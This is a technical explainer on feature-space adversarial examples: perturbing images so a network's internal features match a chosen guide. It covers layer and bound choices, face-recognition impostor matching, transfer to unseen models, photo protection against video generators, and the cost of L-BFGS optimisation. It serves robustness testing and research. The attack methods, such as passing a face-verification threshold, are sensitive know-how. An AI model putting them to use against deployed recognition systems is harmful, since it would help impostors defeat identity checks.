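# Feature-space adversarial examples and the cost of computing them

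## What it means to match a representation instead of a label

A feature-space adversarial example, or feature adversary, is an input changed slightly so that a neural network's internal representation of it matches that of a different, chosen input. The original input is the source, and the chosen input is the guide. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao et al., 2016) gives an example with a photograph of a car as the source and a photograph of a dog as the guide. The altered photograph still looks like the car, but it produces almost the same activity inside the network as the photograph of the dog.

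Feature adversaries are a kind of adversarial example, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) define in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* as an input designed to make a model err while looking like a valid input to a person. Most research on adversarial examples concerns classifiers, where the error is a wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues started this research with images that looked unchanged but that deep networks grossly misclassified. Such an image is a label adversary, because its maker seeks only a wrong output, whatever happens inside the network. In a paper first posted in November 2015, Sabour and colleagues set the target at an inner layer instead of the output. They found their images with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) wrote in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* that L-BFGS requires so much computation that it limits the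 technique's use.

### Layers, representations and gradients

An image classifier of the usual kind is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on, so that a network with n layers computes

f(x) = yₙ( … y₂( y₁(x) ) … )

where x is the image. Stopping after layer k gives a shorter function, φₖ(x). Its output is a vector of activations, and this vector is the representation of x at layer k (other names for it are features and embedding). Caffenet, the network that Sabour and colleagues studied most, takes in 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, which makes 154,587 numbers. FC7, a fully connected layer near the end of the chain, turns them into 4,096. The early layers still keep a good deal of the picture's spatial layout, while the late ones hold what the network needs to tell one class from another.

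Making an adversarial example means adjusting the image while holding the network's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights. Each adjustment uses the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. A forward pass computes the activations from the image up to layer k, and a backward pass then applies the chain rule from the loss down to the pixels to compute the whole gradient at once. Changing the pixel values against the gradient lowers the loss if the steps are small enough.

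Feature matching requires access to the network's architecture and weights, but not its training data. Wiyatno and colleagues call this white-box access, meaning complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines the term more strictly. Under its definition, a white-box attacker also knows the training data, and someone who has the model and its parameters without the data counts as gray-box. Researchers study such well-informed attackers mainly to test a system against the worst case, as NIST explains. People who examine their own model already have the weights.

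The change to the source must also be limited, because otherwise replacing the source with the guide would match the features perfectly. The perturbation bound, delta (δ), is the largest change allowed to any one colour value of a pixel. Sabour and colleagues mostly set it at 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, which they judged visually negligible. The bound defines a box around the source. At a setting of 10, each colour value can move up to 10 levels in either direction, regardless of the others.

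### The objective

Szegedy and colleagues had searched for a perturbation that makes the network's loss for a chosen wrong label small, with a penalty on the perturbation's squared size. Sabour and colleagues kept the search over pixels and replaced the rest. With s for the source and g for the guide, their problem is

minimise ‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(g)‖² over x, subject to ‖x − s‖∞ ≤ δ

The first expression is the squared Euclidean distance between the features of the altered image and those of the guide. The second is the largest change to any one pixel. Neither expression contains a class label. The guide enters only through its feature vector, which a single forward pass computes before the search starts.

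Rozsa and colleagues use half the squared distance, which has its minimum at the same place and a slightly simpler gradient. Each feature contributes its distance from its target times how strongly it responds to a given pixel, and the gradient for that pixel is the sum of these contributions. A pixel can therefore have a large gradient because the features it affects are far from their targets, or just because they are very sensitive to it.

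Sabour and colleagues measure how close a match came by dividing the distance from adversary to guide by the distance from source to guide. This distance ratio is 1 when the search has made no progress and 0 when the features agree exactly. It averaged 0.12 at FC7 of Caffenet with delta at 10, and was higher at early layers and under tighter bounds.

Matching a representation is a stronger condition than matching a label. In a pure chain, everything after layer k depends on the image only through φₖ(x), so if the features at layer k match the guide's exactly, the features at every later layer and the label match too. A matching label does not imply matching features, because a class takes up a large region of feature space and an image can enter that region far from any ordinary member of the class. Sabour and colleagues did not include a target label in their optimisation, yet in 100 random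 source-guide pairs on Caffenet, matched at FC7 with delta at 10, the network gave the altered image the guide's label 95% of the time and never the source's label. The other networks they tried gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

The two kinds of adversary also affect the intermediate layers differently. One measure is the share of units active for both the source and the adversary, out of all units active for either. At FC7, the share was 39% for label adversaries and 12% for feature adversaries. At the third convolutional layer, well before the output, it was 85% for label adversaries and 60% for feature adversaries. So a label adversary activates largely the same units as the source through much of the network, while a feature adversary deactivates many of those units and activates others.

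Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) reached a similar view of label attacks in *FDA* by reconstructing pictures from the inner features of attacked images. One attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and returns to the permitted region after each. When PGD was used to cause a wrong label, the reconstruction looked remarkably like one from the clean image. A test that counts only flipped labels can therefore miss most of what a representation would reveal and make a network's features look more damaged than they are.

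### Systems that compare features directly

Many applications, such as face recognition, have no label to attack. The people a face recognition system must recognise are usually not the people in its training photographs, so the network has no output that stands for them. Rozsa and colleagues describe how engineers instead remove the last layer, take the features just below it, and average them over several photographs of a person to form a template. A new photograph counts as that person if its features lie within a threshold distance of the template. In their own test system, built on the VGG Face network, they set the threshold at a cosine distance of 0.1544 so that one impostor comparison in a thousand would pass without any attack. Attacking such a system is therefore a feature-matching problem, though slightly easier than the objective above because the search can stop as soon as the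 distance drops below the threshold.

Image search systems also reduce each picture to a feature vector, called a descriptor and scaled to length one, and return the stored pictures whose descriptors are nearest to the query's. In *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) altered a photograph of a flower until its descriptor matched that of a picture the user wanted to keep private. If the two descriptors are identical, the user gets the same search results without sending the private picture to the search company. Their loss penalises the squared change to the image instead of imposing a hard bound as Sabour and colleagues do, so the size of the change depends on the penalty's weight.

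In more recent models, the guide can be text. CLIP and similar models learn to place an image and its caption near each other in a shared space, so an attacker can push an image towards the embedding of a piece of text. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) tested whether success at this carries over outside the attacked model. They attacked six such encoders at bounds of 4, 16 and 64 out of 255, pulling each image towards the text and away from its own class, then used a separately trained classifier to measure evidence of the target. For the ordinary CLIP model, the correlation between this evidence and how far an image had moved towards the target in CLIP's own space was about zero. For adversarially trained encoders, it was positive but moderate, from 0.24 to 0.51. The average evidence did not reach the level produced by a half-and-half blend with a real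 picture of the target in any condition, but three conditions came close enough that Yang and Zhou leave the question of practical recovery open.

That fits what Sabour and colleagues had seen with their much older networks. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the images made for one of them, but usually didn't assign the guide's label. A feature match is primarily a fact about one network at one layer. That is fine for a tester studying that network, but it means the match isn't evidence that the image now "contains" the guide in some general sense.

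Feature-space perturbations can also help explain why a network treats two images as similar. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) change one of a pair of face photographs step by step to lower the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. They then blur the sizes of the pixel changes to produce a map of the regions that made the embeddings similar.

### Other attacks that go by the same name

The phrase "feature-space attack" has at least two further meanings, and search results mix them freely.

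*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) uses the early layers of a trained network to encode an image as features. The attack changes the mean and variance of the activations in each channel, which research on artistic style transfer treats as an image's style, and a decoder converts the altered features into pixels. The search stops when the classifier under attack gives a wrong label. Xu and colleagues therefore change features to get a wrong label, whereas Sabour and colleagues change pixels to get target features. The attack doesn't limit the pixel changes, which are often much larger than usual, but the results tend to look natural because the changes follow the colours and outlines already in the image. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) describes a related method that perturbs the middle layers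 of the decoder and keeps the reconstructed image as close to the original as misclassification permits.

The other meaning covers attacks that push features away from their original values without a guide. The Feature Disruptive Attack of Ganeshan and colleagues goes through the network layer by layer, treats activations above the local average as support for the current prediction, and lowers them while raising the rest. With a pixel bound of 8 and ten steps, the features just before the output of a 152-layer ResNet were at a cosine distance of 0.81 from the clean image's, against 0.37 to 0.60 for three label attacks with the same budget. On Inception-V3, the gap was much narrower, 0.55 against 0.41 to 0.51. Tolias and colleagues describe the equivalent for image search, which aims to alter a picture so that it no longer turns up among its near-duplicates.

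A feature adversary has to match a particular representation, which is more demanding than pushing a representation away from its starting point in any direction. A method that takes little compute and works for disruption may therefore fail at matching, and its success rate on one task does not predict its success rate on the other.

### Counting the cost

In nearly every method for finding feature adversaries, most of the computation goes into gradient evaluations. Each one is a forward and a backward pass through the network to obtain the gradient at the current image. The number of gradient evaluations is a convenient measure of computation because it does not depend on the hardware. Zhang and Günther, for example, run 500 steps for each map, and every step needs a new gradient, so one map takes 500 gradient evaluations. This measure leaves out the optimiser's own arithmetic and memory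 use, which are small for simple methods but larger for some others.

The research institute Epoch AI counted the operations in training and found that a deep network's backward pass typically takes about twice as many as its forward pass. Roughly half of the backward operations compute gradients for the weights, and the other half carry the gradient down to the layer below. Someone who changes only the image can skip the weight gradients, so a gradient evaluation should take about as much computation as two forward passes, compared with three in training. This estimate is inferred from Epoch AI's table, not measured. A loss at layer k also needs only the layers up to k.

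The number of evaluations that a search needs depends on how it uses each gradient, and a problem with two pixels is enough to show why. Let the image be (x₁, x₂) and let the network compute the features (10·x₁, x₂), so that the first feature is ten times as sensitive to its pixel as the second. The source is (0, 0), the guide's features are (5, 0.8), and delta is 1. With half the squared distance as the loss,

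L = ½ [ (10·x₁ − 5)² + (x₂ − 0.8)² ]

the search starts at L = ½ (25 + 0.64) = 12.82. The gradient there is (10 · (0 − 5), 0 − 0.8), or (−50, −0.8). Both components are negative, so both pixels should go up. One can read the exact answer off the formula: x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.8, where the loss is zero and both pixels are inside the bound.

The first pixel's gradient is more than sixty times the second's, even though the second pixel must change more. The gradient has the right signs but badly wrong proportions, and this is hard to detect from the loss. Moving the first pixel to 0.5 and leaving the second at 0 would reduce the loss from 12.82 to 0.32 and the distance ratio from 1 to about 0.16, while leaving one of the two features unchanged.

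## Choosing the layer, the target, the distance and the bound

The layer, target, distance and bound were given in the two-pixel problem, but on a real network the tester has to choose all four before running an optimiser. These choices affect how close a match can get and how much computation is needed, because some reduce the computation per gradient evaluation and others multiply the number of searches.

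### The layer and the size of the bound

Sabour and colleagues varied the layer and the bound together on Caffenet. They searched at the late layer FC7 and at two early layers, with the bound delta set to 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and averaged the distance ratios. The early layers were Conv2, the second convolutional layer, and Norm2, a pooled and normalised version of Conv2's output. They repeated the searches on copies of the network with random weights.

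| Layer | Weights | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 15 | δ = 20 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Conv2 | random, orthonormal | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Conv2 | random | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Norm2 | trained | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Norm2 | random, orthonormal | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Norm2 | random | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
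| FC7 | trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| FC7 | random, orthonormal | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| FC7 | random | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

At FC7 of the trained network, the ratio falls from 0.32 at a delta of 5 to 0.12 at 10 and 0.05 at 25. At Conv2 it is 0.79, 0.66 and 0.45 at the same settings, so the match at Conv2 is worse under the loosest bound than the match at FC7 under the tightest. Raising delta from 5 to 10 at FC7 removes another 20% of the original distance, but raising it from 15 to 25 removes only 2%, so a tester who works at a late layer gains little by allowing visible noise. At Conv2, each increase of 5 still improves the match. In their first set of example pictures, Sabour and colleagues used a delta of 5 for FC7, 10 for the last pooling layer (Pool5) and 15 for the third convolutional layer (Conv3). The noise was easier to see at the larger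 settings, but they could not make out the guide in the noise.

Sabour and colleagues concluded that the relation between a layer's size and the achievable distance is not straightforward. The early layer Conv2 produces 186,624 numbers, more than the image contains, while Pool5 produces 9,216 and FC7 fewer still. But the ratios do not consistently follow size. Norm2's are almost the same as Conv2's, although it produces only 43,264 numbers, less than a quarter as many. The search also gets closer to the guide at Conv3 than at Norm2, although Conv3 produces 64,896 numbers, half as many again.

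A likelier explanation is how much of the image each unit responds to. A unit in an early convolutional layer depends on a small patch, so its activation can be changed only through the pixels in that patch, each by at most delta. A unit in FC7 depends on the whole image and can add up small changes across it. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the size of this area, called the receptive field, may be a factor along with network depth, but they leave the question to future work.

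Using an early layer reduces the computation for each gradient evaluation, but this helps little if the search ends with two thirds of the original distance left.

A late layer is not always a good choice either. When Sabour and colleagues used a Caffenet fine-tuned on a narrower set of pictures sorted by photographic style, searches at FC7 often stopped far from the guide, though searches one layer later, on the unnormalised class scores, worked readily. They suspected that the fine-tuning had distorted FC7 so that Euclidean distance there was no longer a useful loss.

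### What the random networks suggest about the cause

The untrained copies of Caffenet had the same layers as the trained one. In one version, Sabour and colleagues drew the weights from the distribution normally used to start training. In the other, they converted those weights into an orthonormal set, vectors of length one at right angles to one another.

At FC7, the orthonormal network gave nearly the same ratios as the trained one at every bound. The plain random network was harder to match at small bounds. Its ratio was 0.52 at a delta of 5, compared with 0.32 for the trained network, but the two were similar by a delta of 20. At Conv2, both random networks were harder to match than the trained one at every bound. Sabour and colleagues report a gap of at most 10% for orthonormal weights at Conv2, but their averages differ by up to 0.14.

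Feature adversaries can therefore exist in untrained networks. Sabour and colleagues suggest that something about the architecture may be enough to produce them, although the difference between the two random versions shows that the weights matter too. A low distance ratio on a trained network therefore isn't evidence of a fault in what the network learned. Running the same search on a randomly initialised copy is a sensible control, and it takes about as many gradient evaluations as the original test.

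### One guide, an average or an arbitrary vector

With a single guide image, one forward pass computes the target features. At least one image, the guide itself, produces exactly those features, but it usually lies far outside the bound.

A tester who wants the adversary to resemble a class or a person, instead of one photograph, can average the features of several guides. Rozsa and colleagues' face templates are averages of this kind. With m guides and ḡ for the mean of their feature vectors, the squared distances obey

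(1/m) Σᵢ ‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(gᵢ)‖² = ‖φₖ(x) − ḡ‖² + (1/m) Σᵢ ‖φₖ(gᵢ) − ḡ‖²

The last term does not depend on x, so minimising the average squared distance to all the guides is the same as minimising the squared distance to their mean. Using m guides instead of one adds m − 1 forward passes before the search starts, but each step of the search takes the same amount of computation.

The mean may be harder to reach, however. Many networks apply a rectifier (ReLU) after each layer, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves a large share of the units inactive for any image. A unit is zero in the mean only if it was inactive for every guide, so the mean of many guides tends to have far more active units than any real image produces. Some of the remaining distance may therefore be due to the target rather than the optimiser.

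The problem is worse when the target is an arbitrary vector. If the target value for a rectified unit is −2, the error at that unit can never fall below 2. Text embeddings, which Yang and Zhou used as targets for CLIP, come from a different encoder, so there may be no image that produces them exactly. One way to check whether a target is reachable is to search without the pixel bound. If even that search stalls, tuning the optimiser under the bound probably won't help.

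The choice of guide image seems to matter less at a late layer. Sabour and colleagues tried more than 20,000 source-guide pairs at FC7, and at a delta of 5 the search brought the ratio below 0.8 in all but 0.1% of them. The ratio can mislead when comparing guides, though, because its denominator is the distance from source to guide, which differs between guides. If one guide starts at a distance of 20 and the search reaches a ratio of 0.3, the remaining distance is 6. If another starts at 100 and the search reaches 0.12, the remaining distance is 12, so the first match is closer despite its higher ratio. One can also estimate, before searching, how large an input change each target would need.

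### Euclidean and cosine distance

Euclidean distance compares two feature vectors component by component. Cosine distance, 1 − (a·b)/(‖a‖‖b‖), compares only their directions. For vectors of length one,

‖a − b‖² = 2 (1 − a·b)

so the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, and both rank candidates in the same order. They can disagree only when lengths differ. Take a guide with features (3, 4) and two candidates, (6, 8) and (4, 3). The candidate (6, 8) points in exactly the guide's direction, which makes its cosine distance 0, but its Euclidean distance is 5. For (4, 3) the cosine distance is 0.04 and the Euclidean distance about 1.4. A cosine search prefers (6, 8), and a Euclidean search prefers (4, 3).

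Euclidean and cosine distance take practically the same amount of computation, so the choice should depend on how the features are used next. Face recognition and image search systems often compare directions, in which case matching length as well makes the search harder than necessary. Length matters if further layers process the features. A vector in the guide's direction but half as long gives class scores half as large, apart from the layer's fixed offset, and this may lower the network's confidence or even change the predicted class. Sabour and colleagues searched with Euclidean distance but used cosine distance to find nearest neighbours in some of their tests, because they doubted that Euclidean distance stays meaningful in a space as large as Pool5's.

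Convolutional layers raise a further difficulty because their features keep the layout of the picture. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, give the example of a source with a cat on the left and a guide with a dog on the right. Minimizing Euclidean distance then requires dog-like features on the right, so part of the search is spent on moving features around. They propose comparing statistics that ignore position. One version matches the mean and variance of each channel over the whole feature map. The other takes more computation because it compares the feature vectors at every pair of positions. For a 13 by 13 map, that means 28,561 pairs between adversary and guide alone.

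Gao and colleagues judged the results by how often a different network gave the altered image the guide's class. When they searched on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121, Euclidean matching succeeded in 1.96% of cases, matching mean and variance in 3.92%, and the best pairwise version in 7.36%, compared with 3.96% for an ordinary label attack. But when they searched on VGG-19, the label attack did slightly better than all their methods on each of the other three networks.

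Matching these statistics is not enough to produce a feature adversary in the strict sense, because two feature maps can have identical means and variances and still differ at every position. The distance ratio can therefore be above 0 even when the statistics match exactly. A fully connected layer such as FC7 has no spatial layout, so the objection to Euclidean distance doesn't apply there.

### A hard limit or a penalty

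With a hard limit on a scale from 0 to 255, the problem is

minimise ‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(g)‖² subject to max(0, sᵢ − δ) ≤ xᵢ ≤ min(255, sᵢ + δ) for every pixel value i

The outer maximum and minimum keep the result a valid picture. With a penalty, the limit of delta disappears and the size of the change joins the loss:

minimise ‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(g)‖² + c ‖x − s‖²

The second form comes from Szegedy and colleagues' label attack, in which they searched over c for the smallest change that produced the wrong label. Each value of c needs its own optimization run, so trying five values takes roughly five times as many gradient evaluations. Feature matching doesn't aim for a label change, so the tester also has to decide what feature distance is close enough.

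A value of c is also hard to reuse. If the features at another layer are ten times as large, their squared distances are a hundred times as large, and the penalty has little effect at the old value of c. Delta is measured in pixel levels, so it means the same thing at every layer. Sabour and colleagues found that a fixed delta of 10 worked well for different intermediate layers, several networks and most images, so they did not have to tune it for each image.

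A penalty and a hard limit also distribute the change differently. In the two-pixel problem, the features are (10·x₁, x₂), the source is (0, 0) and the target is (5, 0.8). Adding a penalty of ½(x₁² + x₂²) to the loss moves the solution from (0.5, 0.8) to about (0.495, 0.4), with a distance ratio of 0.08. The penalty barely affects the sensitive pixel but halves the change in the other. A hard limit of 0.495 on each pixel's change gives (0.495, 0.495) and a ratio of 0.06. For the same largest change, the hard limit gets closer to the target because changes within the limit add nothing to the loss, while the penalty gives a smaller total squared change. These results don't show which image looks better to a person. Sabour and colleagues thought limiting the largest change was better for this purpose than using a squared-size measure, but acknowledged that neither is the best available model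 of human vision.

### Matching several layers at once

If matches were exact, one layer would be enough, because the later ones would follow. Real matches are partial, and later layers can amplify the part that is left over. A tester can therefore add up the distances at several layers:

minimise Σₖ wₖ ‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(g)‖² / nₖ

Here nₖ is the number of features at layer k and wₖ is a weight the tester sets. Without dividing by nₖ, Conv2 would contribute about 45 times as many terms as FC7 and could outweigh it. Extra layers don't require more gradient evaluations, because one forward pass computes every layer up to the deepest and one backward pass computes the gradient of the whole sum.

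Image-to-video generators turn a photo and a text prompt into a clip, so they can be used to fake a video of a real person. *Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to protect photos, altering a photo slightly so that the generated video is distorted and no longer resembles the person. The generators it studies contain an encoder, which compresses the photo, and a denoiser, which turns random noise into video over many rounds, conditioned on the compressed photo.

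One part of their loss is feature matching as defined here, with an unrelated picture as the guide. It sums the squared distances between the altered photo's features and the guide's at layers of both the encoder and the denoiser. The denoiser's features also depend on the random noise and the round, so the loss is averaged over both.

Another part, which they call internal representation collapse, has no guide and instead pulls the features of the denoiser's last layers towards those of its own third layer. Vu and colleagues had visualised the layers of two generators and found recognisable content only after the 19th layer in Open-Sora and the 27th in CogVideoX, with almost none at the third. Making late layers resemble the third should therefore remove content. Both sets of features change as the photo changes, so the search has no fixed target.

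They measured each part's contribution on CogVideoX with a score that compares the face in the generated video with the face in the original photo, where lower means better protection. A loss that only disrupts the denoising scored 0.582. Added separately, the collapse term lowered this to 0.535, guide matching in the encoder to 0.507, and guide matching in the denoiser to 0.493. Matching in both places scored 0.484, all three additions together scored 0.476, and two further image-similarity terms lowered the score to 0.462. Pulling towards a guide beat pushing away from the original photo by 0.007 in the encoder and 0.014 in the denoiser. The averages have no error margins, so the smaller differences may be noise.

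Using more layers did not always help. Applying the collapse term to only the last layer gave a score of 0.460, to the last three 0.462, and to all layers after the 27th 0.458. A likely reason is that neighbouring late layers carry much the same information, whereas the encoder and the denoiser process the photo differently. Loosening a bound did not always help either. Vu and colleagues kept an overall limit of 16 out of 255 and varied a separate limit on colour changes, which gave scores of 0.469 at 8, 0.462 at 16 and 0.473 at 32. They used 200 updates per photo.

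### When the example must work on another model

So far the aim has been to get a match on the network that supplies the gradients. Attackers often have no access to the target network, so they have to compute the example on a substitute and hope that it transfers. The 54% that Sabour and colleagues measured in 2015, averaged over several networks, was an early sign that this can work for feature adversaries, at least when any wrong label is enough.

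*Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025) gives the usual explanation for transfer, which is that networks with different architectures learn partly similar features, and a large shift in the middle of a network tends to go with a large shift at its output. This better explains why other networks make errors than why they agree on a particular class.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) traces targeted transfer by feature matching to work in 2017 and 2019 that pulled an image towards a single picture of the target class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, describe the weakness of that approach: success depends heavily on which picture the attacker picks, and the method scales poorly to large networks and datasets. They replace the single point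 with a region. For each layer and class of interest, they train a small classifier that estimates the probability that a set of features came from that class. The attack then maximises

Σₖ λₖ [ pₖ(target class | φₖ(x)) + η ‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(s)‖ / ‖φₖ(s)‖ ]

where the weights λₖ add up to one and η sets how strongly the search pushes away from the source. They call it the Feature Distribution Attack, whose initials, FDA, are the same as those of Ganeshan and colleagues' unrelated method.

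Inkawhich and colleagues computed adversarial examples on ResNet-50, with a bound of 16 out of 255 and ten steps, and tested them on DenseNet-121. A label attack that used only the output made DenseNet-121 predict the target class in 3.0% of attempts. Their method did so in 19.4% of attempts with one layer, 38.6% with five layers, and 57.9% with five layers plus the label loss at the output. Each percentage is an average over 75,000 attempts.

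Adding the label loss lowered the success rate when the substitute had far more classes than the other network. With a ResNet-50 substitute trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and a DenseNet-121 trained on 15 broader ones, an attack using five layers succeeded 45.5% of the time without the label loss and 36.3% with it. Inkawhich and colleagues think the decision boundaries of the two networks differ too much for the output to be a useful guide. Between two networks with different but overlapping sets of 15 classes, the label loss raised success slightly, from 61.9% to 63.1% in one direction. When the substitute had 15 classes and the other network had 1,000, the label loss made almost no difference, and the best success rates were only about 12%.

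The ten gradient evaluations per image don't include the preparation. To cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes at five layers, the attacker has to train 5,000 small classifiers and search for the best combination of layers. Inkawhich and colleagues say each classifier takes very little compute to train, while Gao and colleagues consider the training computationally demanding and avoid it in their own method. They can both be right, because the training compute per image depends on how many classes the attacker wants to target and how many images are made with the same classifiers.

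The layer that gives the best transfer may not be the one with the lowest distance ratio. Gao and colleagues found that deeper layers transferred better from DenseNet-121, but middle layers were best on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3. This pattern depended on the network used to compute the examples and very little on the network used to test them. An attacker can therefore choose the layer once, testing on any second network in place of the one they want to attack.

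The choice of target class affects transfer much more than the choice of guide seems to affect a match at FC7. Gao and colleagues ranked the classes by the probability the network assigned to each for the unaltered image. When they transferred examples from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, their best method succeeded 37.98% of the time when the target was the second-ranked class and 1.74% when it was the last. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the testers picked the targets.

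*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a hundred transfer methods under common settings, with a bound of 16 out of 255 and ResNet-50 as the usual substitute. By default, it allows 10 steps for attacks that accept any wrong label and 300 for attacks that aim for a chosen class. The results also show that a better fit on the substitute can hurt transfer. A single signed step fooled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and VGG-16 54.6%, while ten smaller steps fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but VGG-16 only 36.5%.

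L2T, which aims for a chosen class and transforms the image before computing each gradient, succeeded 80.5% of the time on VGG-16 and 41.5% on a vision transformer, but 0.2% on an adversarially trained network. Another attack of this kind, whose loss includes a feature-similarity term, succeeded every time on ResNet-50 but 6.2% of the time on VGG-16, so a feature term doesn't guarantee transfer. L2T's success rates are well above those from 2020, but the gap isn't due to better methods alone, because the test images differ and the searches are much longer.

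For video generators, how much of the effect was lost in transfer depended on the architecture. Photos that Vu and colleagues altered using CogVideoX lowered the face score on Open-Sora to 0.467, close to the 0.461 they got by using Open-Sora itself. Both generators have transformer denoisers. On DynamiCrafter, which has an older convolutional design, untouched photos scored 0.528, transferred photos 0.294, and photos altered using DynamiCrafter itself 0.151. On the more recent Wan2.2, the transferred photos lowered the score from 0.672 to 0.439, while the best competing method lowered it only to 0.538. The competing methods used a different optimiser, so the choice of features may not explain the whole difference.

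## Why the original L-BFGS optimisation was expensive

Once the tester has chosen the layer, guide, distance and bound, they must minimise a function of the pixel values. Sabour and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, the version of L-BFGS that respects limits on each variable. An earlier paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), notes that training networks on adversarial examples had been impractical because of "expensive constrained optimization in the inner loop". That remark concerned label adversaries, and training needs new ones as the network changes. A tester who wants a few hundred feature adversaries for a fixed network has a different task, so they need to know which part of the optimisation takes so much computation.

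### From Newton's method to a few stored steps

L-BFGS approximates Newton's method, which replaces the loss near the current image with a quadratic:

L(x + p) ≈ L(x) + gᵀp + ½ pᵀA p

Here p is a change to the image, g is the gradient, and A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian describes curvature, or how quickly each component of the gradient changes as each pixel changes. If the quadratic curves upwards in every direction, its minimum is at p = −A⁻¹g, and Newton's method moves there.

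In the two-pixel problem, the gradient at the start is (−50, −0.8), and the curvatures are 100 for the first pixel and 1 for the second. Dividing each component by its curvature corrects the gradient's proportions, and reversing the sign then gives a step of (0.5, 0.8), which is the exact answer.

For Caffenet's 154,587 inputs, the Hessian has 23.9 billion entries, which take about 96 GB at 4 bytes each. Symmetry halves the storage, but computing the entries is also a problem. The textbook chapter *Large-Scale Unconstrained Optimization* explains that one extra gradient evaluation at a nearby point gives the approximate product of the Hessian and any vector. Building the whole matrix this way would take 154,587 extra evaluations, one per column, for a single Newton step.

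Quasi-Newton methods instead estimate curvature from gradients that the search has already computed. After each step, they record two vectors:

s = new image − old image
y = new gradient − old gradient

On a quadratic, y = A s, so each pair shows the curvature along one direction. The BFGS method, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, maintains an estimate H of the inverse Hessian and updates it with each pair:

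H_new = (I − ρ s yᵀ) H (I − ρ y sᵀ) + ρ s sᵀ, where ρ = 1 / (yᵀs)

The new estimate satisfies H_new y = s, so it agrees exactly with the latest observation. But H is as large as the Hessian. In 1980, Nocedal's *Updating Quasi-Newton Matrices With Limited Storage* proposed keeping only the last m (s, y) pairs and never writing out H. This method is called limited-memory BFGS, or L-BFGS. Ten pairs for Caffenet take about 12 MB.

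The optimiser only needs the product of H and the current gradient. Nocedal computes it with two loops over the stored pairs:

1. Set q = g.
2. For each pair, from newest to oldest, compute aᵢ = ρᵢ sᵢᵀq and replace q with q − aᵢ yᵢ.
3. Set r = γ q, where γ is a single number that sets the overall scale.
4. For each pair, from oldest to newest, compute bᵢ = ρᵢ yᵢᵀr and replace r with r + (aᵢ − bᵢ) sᵢ.
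5. Search in the direction d = −r.

With no stored pairs, d is the negative gradient. In *On the Limited Memory BFGS Method for Large Scale Optimization* (1989), Liu and Nocedal compared several ways of setting the scale. They recommend recomputing γ = sᵀy / yᵀy from the newest pair at every iteration, which adds almost no work and greatly reduced the number of function evaluations on some problems.

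The optimiser then chooses how far to move along d. It tries a step length t, computes the loss and gradient at x + t·d, and accepts t if it passes two tests, called the Wolfe conditions. In Nocedal's version, the loss must fall by at least 0.0001 times the decrease predicted from the initial slope, and the size of the slope along d must fall below 0.9 times its initial value. The first test rejects steps that reduce the loss too little for their length. The second rejects steps that are too short and ensures that yᵀs is positive, without which the next direction might not lead downhill.

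Each step length tried in the line search takes one gradient evaluation. Nocedal's 1980 code always tried at least two step lengths before accepting one. Liu and Nocedal dropped this requirement, so their version tries t = 1 first and accepts it if it meets the conditions. They recommend this looser line search when the function and gradient take a lot of computation, and a more careful one when they take little. A loose search makes sense here because evaluating a deep network takes a lot of computation.

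### Two iterations for the two-pixel problem

In the two-pixel problem, L-BFGS starts with no stored pairs and moves along the negative gradient, (50, 0.8). The lowest loss along this line is at a step length of about 0.0100, where the image is (0.5001, 0.0080). The first pixel is almost right and the second has barely moved. The new gradient is (0.0127, −0.7920), and the search now has its first pair:

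s = (0.5001, 0.0080)
y = (50.01, 0.0080)

An exact line search stops where the slope along the search direction is zero, so the new gradient is perpendicular to s. This makes a = 0, and the first loop leaves the gradient unchanged. The scale γ is 0.0100, which gives r = (0.000127, −0.00792). In the second loop, b is about 0.00025, and subtracting b·s removes nearly all of the first component. The new direction, (−0.0000013, 0.00792), points from the current image straight at the answer, (0.5, 0.8), and a step length of about 100 reaches it.

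The usual first trial, t = 1, would have covered only 1% of the remaining distance, because the first step mainly moved a pixel with curvature 100 and so made γ a hundred times too small for the second pixel. The second Wolfe condition rejects this trial because the slope at t = 1 is still 99% of its initial value. On a quadratic, the slope along a line changes at a constant rate, so the slopes at the start and at one trial point are enough to calculate where the minimum is. The whole search therefore takes five gradient evaluations, one at the start and two in each of the two iterations.

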